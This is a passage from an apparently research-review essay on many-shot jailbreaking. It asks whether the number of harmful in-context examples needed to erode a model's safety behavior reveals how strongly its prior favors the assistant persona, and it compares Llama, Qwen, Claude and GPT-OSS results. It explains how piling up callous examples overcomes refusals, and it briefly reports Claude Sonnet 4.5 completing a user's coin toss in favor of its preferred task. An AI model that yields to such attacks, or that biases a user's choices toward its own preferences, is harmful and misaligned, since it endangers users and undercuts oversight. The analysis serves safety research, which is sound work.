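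With a starting rate of 68%, most of these models had little resistance left for examples to overcome, so the averages are almost no help in estimating how many examples better-protected models withstand, which can be dozens or hundreds. The two Qwen models began lower and rose more steeply. Pernisi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's multilingual design protected it. This is reasonable, since safety training mostly in English may carry over poorly to Italian. But Qwen also differs from the other families in its data and training, and the researchers did not check the explanation by running the same questions in English.

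Models of similar size can also respond differently in English. In tests by Orgad and colleagues, harmfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B climbed sharply between 8 and 32 examples, while those of the two larger Qwen models rose slowly. Yet Chen and colleagues saw similar internal changes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the number of examples grew from 1 to 16, both models' activations for one fixed harmful request moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. The two-dimensional projection they used cannot show how far the activations must move before a model's answers change, and that threshold may differ between families even if the movement looks alike.

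Two versions of the same model can need very different numbers of examples, even when their parameter counts are nearly equal. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the two Qwen models, removing some of their weights, harmfulness stayed almost flat as they added examples. The pruned models sometimes produced garbled or off-topic text, so damage to their general abilities may explain part of this.

### What changes along with size and family

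Hardly any of these comparisons isolates one cause. The five Claude 2.0 models come closest to varying size alone. In the Llama comparison, the two small models are version 3.2 and the two large ones are version 3.1. Arora and colleagues also ran the 405-billion-parameter model at lower numerical precision through an outside provider. Pal ran most of the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through hosting services, so compression and any filters on the hosted models changed along with size.

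Model families differ in training recipe as well as size. If one company's model needs twice as many examples as another's, the cause could be a lower prior on the behavior, less learning from each example, or training on long prompts full of bad examples, which Meta reports doing for Llama 3. We cannot tell which from the number of examples alone. Published crossover fits for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models show that one formula can describe several families, but they do not explain why the numbers differ.

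The context window limits how many examples a study can test. At 30 tokens per question, the prompts that Arora and colleagues used have room for about 120 usable examples in Gemma and 240 in Llama. A behavior that returns after 150 examples would therefore appear only in Llama, even if the two models responded identically.

The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of model. Claude 2.0 needed at least 25 times as many examples to answer half of the violent or hateful requests as it needed to insult users half the time. Anil and colleagues also note that the four categories of policy-breaking requests had similar exponents in Claude 2.0, so their curves differ mainly in height. Comparing two models therefore requires the same questions, and preferably several behaviors, because post-training may have suppressed some behaviors more strongly in one model than in the other.

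A cleaner experiment would use one model family in at least four sizes, with the same post-training data, and measure the log-odds of the same yes/no answers with zero to several hundred examples in the prompt. Including the base models would show whether larger models learn faster before safety training or only after it. Larger synthetic networks needed more post-training before their priors shifted, so identical training might suppress a behavior less thoroughly in a large model. Adjusting the training so that every size starts at the same log-odds would isolate the speed of learning.

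### Current and reasoning models

Major developers' 2026 system cards, which report on new models' abilities and safety, do not appear to include a curve of suppressed behavior against the number of examples. Some research papers vary the number of examples on recent models, but none gives the log-odds curve of a yes/no behavior in a current frontier model.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any such study. All of them accept images as well as text: Qwen3-VL in sizes from 2 to 30 billion parameters, Kimi-VL, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. Every model gave harmful answers more often as the number of examples grew. The effect has therefore persisted beyond the models of 2023, but the prompts included images, so the results may not predict how the same models respond to text alone. OpenAI and Google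 have since released newer models.

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with the linear Bayesian formula, applied to a safe and a harmful mode. To test the idea of two modes, they collected internal states of Qwen3-VL 8B under different sets of examples and fitted mixtures of one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and complexity. This is limited support because the researchers varied the prompts, and two broad kinds of prompt could produce two clusters even if the model does no inference about who is speaking.

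For text, the results on recent models are patchier. Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% for DeepSeek-V3, far below Claude 2.0's average of 59%, even though they used longer prompts. The test sets differ, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress by developers. GPT-OSS 20B, which barely responded to the mix of examples in Dai and Patel's tests, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

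That stability may not extend to long prompts in general. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B and 120B on prompts of different lengths but did not vary the number of examples. When the models had to infer a harmful aim from information in the prompt, safe responses fell from 89% to 65% in the smaller model and from 92% to 69% in the larger one as the context grew to 64,000 tokens. The decline was almost the same in both models despite the sixfold difference in size. When the prompt stated the harmful request openly, the smaller model still responded safely 92% of the time at that length. Many-shot prompts usually end with an open request, so length alone may distort their results less than the declines to 65% and 69% suggest. But a many-shot study of reasoning models would still need harmless prompts of equal length for comparison, especially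 since *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that length had a strong influence in older models.

Reasoning also makes the curve harder to measure. In an ordinary instruct model, one run gives the probability of "yes" directly. A reasoning model first writes a chain of intermediate text, and the probability of "yes" depends on that text. The overall probability is an average over all the chains the model might write. Researchers can only estimate it by running the model many times at each number of examples. If one chain in a thousand leads to the callous answer, a few hundred runs may well not include one. Developers are in the best position to publish these curves because they can afford many more runs than outside researchers and can read the token probabilities that most hosted services hide.

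## What the number of examples says about the concentration of the prior

Inferring how concentrated a model's prior is from the number of examples needed to change its behavior requires several assumptions, and the evidence for most of them is mixed. Under those assumptions, if one model still answers as the assistant after 100 callous examples and another stops after 20, the first model's prior was more concentrated on the assistant persona.

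### Defining prior concentration

Prior concentration is the log-odds of the assistant persona against a stated alternative, before the model reads any examples:

$$C=\ln\frac{P(\text{assistant})}{P(\text{alternative})}$$

If the prior odds of a callous character are 1 to 10,000, C is 9.2, which is how much the examples have to raise the log odds to make them even.

C depends on which alternative the assistant is compared with. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on the assistant and spreads the other 1% evenly over 10,000 characters. C is 4.6 against all of them together, but 13.8 against any single one. A model could also have a much higher C against a callous character than against a sarcastic one.

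Prior concentration differs from the model's ability to perform the behavior, which corresponds to P₊, the callous character's own rate of callous answers. A model that can't play a callous character consistently may hardly change its answers even after that character has become the most probable speaker. Prior concentration also differs from the evidence weight. As the two-character table showed, a test without examples reveals little about prior concentration.

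### From a count to a prior

The argument from the number of examples to the prior has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models update like Bayesian learners, so examples add evidence to a starting log-odds.
2. We know how much evidence an example carries, or at least that it carries the same amount in both models.
3. Training changed only the prior.
4. Therefore, a model that needs more examples has a more concentrated prior.

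If the premises were true, the conclusion would follow by simple arithmetic. But without a known evidence weight, the crossover formula gives only the ratio of the starting deficit to that weight. Take two models in which evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples (α = 0.5). Model A has prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and γ = 1, and model B has prior odds of 1 to 100 and γ = 0.5. Both cross over at about 85 examples:

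| Examples | 0 | 20 | 40 | 85 | 128 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

At every prompt length, model A's log-odds are exactly twice model B's, so halving model B's sampling temperature would give it A's log-odds. Training that only made a model more confident in all its answers would have the same effect. It would make the callous answer a hundred times rarer in a test without examples, but the answer would still return after the same number of examples.

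### Do models update like Bayesian learners?

One test of Bayesian updating uses text that a model generates itself. Suppose a model's prompt contains 50 coin tosses, 15 of them heads, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.31 on the next toss. If it generates 25 more tosses, its forecast will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over many runs should stay at 0.31, because the generated tosses add no new information. This is called the martingale property, and it must hold for any Bayesian learner that treats the tosses as interchangeable.

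In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. GPT-4 was the main exception at 25. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short patient records that paired a symptom with a disease.

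Falck and colleagues also checked how quickly the models became more certain as they saw more tosses. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, while GPT-3 and Mistral 7B were close to the right rate. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

These failures don't rule out Bayesian learning, because a Bayesian learner that allowed for the coin changing over time could fail the test too. Small errors also add up when a model generates a long text, but the examples in a many-shot prompt are supplied, not generated by the model. Still, the two-character calculation treats the examples as interchangeable, so the failures are evidence against the exact form of that calculation. Post-training may also matter here, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than the older GPT-3. The paper mentions instruction tuning as a possible reason.

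Such failures can occur even when the order of the examples has no effect. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tested small transformers that learn from past rewards which of several gambles to choose. The networks failed every martingale test, even after the researchers changed the architecture so that order could not matter. But a statistical test can detect very small deviations, so these failures do not show how misleading the Bayesian description would be in practice.

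Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models start with a bias toward heads, and that stating the coin's true bias in the prompt hardly changed this in base models. Showing the models actual tosses changed their forecasts much more. Three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained even after 100. The researchers then showed the models 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 of a coin that did so 25% of the time. The forecasts fairly closely matched a version of Bayes' rule that gives older tosses less weight. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating.

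The Bayesian description works best in networks built to satisfy it. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained tiny transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s drawn from a known prior, so that ideal training would make them exactly Bayesian. They then asked whether knowing a network's prior is enough to work out which prompt will produce a desired output.

With prompts of six symbols, using the prior produced the best possible prompt, or close to it, in most tests. With 50 symbols the results were mixed. On one task, prompts chosen from the prior succeeded about 2% of the time, compared with 61% for a standard method that runs the network at every step. Versions that used the exact prior failed just as badly, so errors in estimating the prior did not cause the failure. Baker and colleagues say that real-world transformers fit the Bayesian description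 "at best loosely".

Even a close fit would not prove that a model infers who is speaking. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted the Bayesian curve to walks through words arranged in a grid or a ring. When the prompt mixed the two kinds of walk equally, the model's activations represented both layouts at once, in separate directions, which copying word pairs from the prompt would not produce. But editing the activations had less effect on pairs that had never appeared in the prompt, which suggests that the model also copies. They conclude that it both infers the layout and copies pairs. If the same is true of callous examples, the number needed partly reflects how readily the model continues a pattern, which has little to do with its prior over characters.

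### How much evidence an example carries

The evidence weight differs between models. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the results of 100 coin tosses one at a time. The models' forecasts moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to an even chance and larger ones often went too far toward certainty. If persona evidence works the same way, a large model that withstands as many examples as a small one must have a more concentrated prior.

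Small models sometimes gave visibly different forecasts when the same tosses were presented in a single prompt rather than over several turns, so a count measured with one layout may not apply to another.

In a second test, Samanta and colleagues had the models infer a viewer's type from a series of movie ratings and predict the viewer's next rating. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve. A model might likewise identify a callous character well before its answers change. The number of examples needed to change its answers would then overstate how concentrated the prior is.

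The personality tests show the same ambiguity. In Llama 3.1 8B, narcissism crossed over later than the other four traits. If the crossover point measured the prior, this would mean that the model found a narcissistic character less probable than a psychopathic one. Bigelow and colleagues suggest instead that the narcissism questions provide weaker evidence, because steering also had less effect on that trait. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B began to match the traits after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more. This could mean that the 70B model has a less concentrated prior, or that it learns more from each example.

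Post-training can change the evidence weight as well. Gupta and colleagues estimated a discount factor for each model, by which the weight of every earlier toss shrinks when a new one arrives. The right-hand columns below convert this factor into the combined weight of all past tosses, measured in fresh ones:

| Model | Factor, base | Factor, instruct | Combined weight, base | Combined weight, instruct |
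|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

The instruct versions of Llama and Gemma discount older coin tosses more heavily than their base versions do, while the instruct version of Mistral discounts them less. Post-training therefore changed how evidence accumulates, but the direction of the change differed between models.

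These particular factors cannot apply to suppressed behavior. At a factor of 0.47, five examples would leave only 2% of the prior's original weight, and later examples would add almost nothing. Yet Orgad and colleagues saw the harmfulness of the same Llama model's answers rise sharply between 8 and 32 examples. The coin's bias also changed halfway through, which favors giving less weight to earlier flips. Researchers therefore have to measure the evidence weight on the suppressed behavior itself, in both versions of the model.

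### The persona selection model

The assumption that training changes only the prior would be natural if post-training worked by choosing among characters the model already knows. This is close to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026. In that model, post-training selects and refines one such character as the assistant. In the strictest version, fine-tuning is itself a kind of Bayesian updating, where each training answer makes the characters who would have given it more probable and the others less probable.

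Some of the evidence for this comes from models' internal activations. Most features found there remain after post-training. A direction that separates the assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Fine-tuning data, instructions and examples in the prompt can all shift activations along directions for traits such as "evil". This last result is the most relevant here because it suggests that training and examples act on the same representation of character.

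Even if the persona selection model is right, training changes more than the prior. Refining the assistant also changes how often it would give a callous answer, which changes the evidence weight. Wolf and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning has this side effect.

Marks and colleagues also doubt that the account is complete, calling the view of fine-tuning as Bayesian updating "somewhat too strong" for the evidence. Some features appear only after post-training. In one study, such features made up less than 1% of the total, but they often concern refusal and other behavior specific to assistants, so their effect on safety could be far out of proportion to their number.

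Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. When the model completed the user's sentence, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even in the user's voice. A new prior over who the assistant is would not obviously cause that change, although Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over to other characters.

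They also consider that training may add something like a content filter, which acts on what the model says no matter which character is speaking. If a filter blocks harmful answers, the number of examples needed to bring them back partly measures the filter's strength. Yes/no questions about personality are probably less affected, since neither answer is dangerous in itself. They expect that much larger amounts of post-training could make the account less accurate, but they had seen no clear sign of this during 2025.

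A persona present throughout pretraining might start with a more concentrated prior. Minder and colleagues tested models trained this way on eight jailbreak benchmarks, but none of the benchmarks measures resistance to accumulating examples.

### What a whole curve can add

A whole curve contains much more information than the crossover point. Models A and B are easy to tell apart at 20 examples, where the callous answer is about ten times more probable in B. But even a well-measured curve may leave the prior very uncertain, because estimating it means extrapolating back to zero examples.

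Suppose we know the crossover point N* and how much each further example adds to the log-odds there, which we can call *s*. Under the formula in which evidence grows as N^(1−α), the prior concentration is

$$C=\frac{s\,N^*}{1-\alpha}$$

With N* = 85 and *s* = 0.054, the answer depends heavily on α:

| α | Implied prior odds | Probability after 40 examples | After 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
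| 0.5 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1 to 10 billion | 0.04 | 0.88 |

The implied priors differ by a factor of 100 million, but the curves are only a few percentage points apart at 40 and 128 examples. The curves differ far more in the first few examples, where the assistant's own slips are also most likely to hide the callous character.

Measuring several behaviors helps distinguish a change in the prior from a change in the evidence weight. Suppose that, before further training, one behavior has prior odds of 1 to 100 and another has prior odds of 1 to 10,000, both with γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

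| | Crossover, first behavior | Crossover, second behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21 | 85 |
| Both prior odds cut a hundredfold | 85 | 191 |
| Both evidence weights halved | 85 | 339 |

The first behavior's crossover rises to 85 under either kind of training, so the second behavior is needed to tell them apart. Halving the evidence weights quadruples both crossover points, while cutting the prior odds raises the crossover point proportionally less for the behavior that started out rarer. This comparison works only if training affects both behaviors equally, which is more plausible for closely related traits than for, say, insults and help with crimes.

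When a base model is compared with its instruct version, the base model provides the "before" row. The published comparison for Llama 3.1 8B is a poor guide, because the fitted efficiency of each example changed too and the base model handled long prompts badly. Checkpoints from successive stages of post-training would be better, because neighboring checkpoints differ less in general abilities.

Researchers may also be able to estimate a prior without the curve. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that different priors can lead to identical predictions, so comparing predictions is not always enough to tell priors apart. They let a small transformer generate long sequences from an empty prompt and inferred the source of each one. In a network trained on coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the recovered biases were spread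 almost evenly too. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered distribution also closely matched the one that Bayes' rule gives.

The equivalent for an assistant would be to generate many conversations from scratch and count how often a callous character appears. If the prior were 1 in 10,000, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that 10,000 conversations contained no such character. The method also assumes that a model generates text the same way it reads it, and the martingale tests cast doubt on that for large language models.

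### Bad examples that stop counting as evidence

Fine-tuning one small model on prompts in which a proper reply follows many bad ones flattened the curve. The obvious explanation is that this training made the prior far more concentrated. Another, which no experiment has yet tested directly, is that the assistant hypothesis came to include bad replies that the assistant did not write, as in the exception to Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Bad examples in the prompt would then no longer be evidence against that hypothesis.

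The number of examples needed to reach the crossover can change even when the prior stays the same. Suppose the callous character gives callous answers 80% of the time, the prior odds of that character against the assistant are 1 to 10,000, and each example counts for a twentieth of its full weight. If a callous example has a probability of 1% under the assistant hypothesis, the crossover happens after 42 examples. If training raises that probability to 40%, it happens after 266. If training raises it to 80%, callous examples are equally probable under both hypotheses, and the crossover never happens.

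The insecure-code experiments are a parallel case, because writing such code was no longer evidence of malice when it was explicitly requested. Marks and colleagues make this argument about training data, and applying it to examples in a prompt extends it beyond what they claim.

This interpretation works only if the model distinguishes answers inserted into the prompt from its own. A model that simply predicts text assigns the next answer the same probability whether a user has already written it or the model is about to write it, so if it predicted another callous answer, it would also give one. In the Llama fine-tuning, the unusual role markers or the scoring of only the final reply might have created this distinction.

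A simpler explanation is that the model learned to refuse after any long run of bad replies. Ending such a prompt with a harmless question would help distinguish the two explanations. The model should refuse that question too if the simpler explanation is right, but answer it normally if it no longer treats the bad examples as evidence about the assistant.
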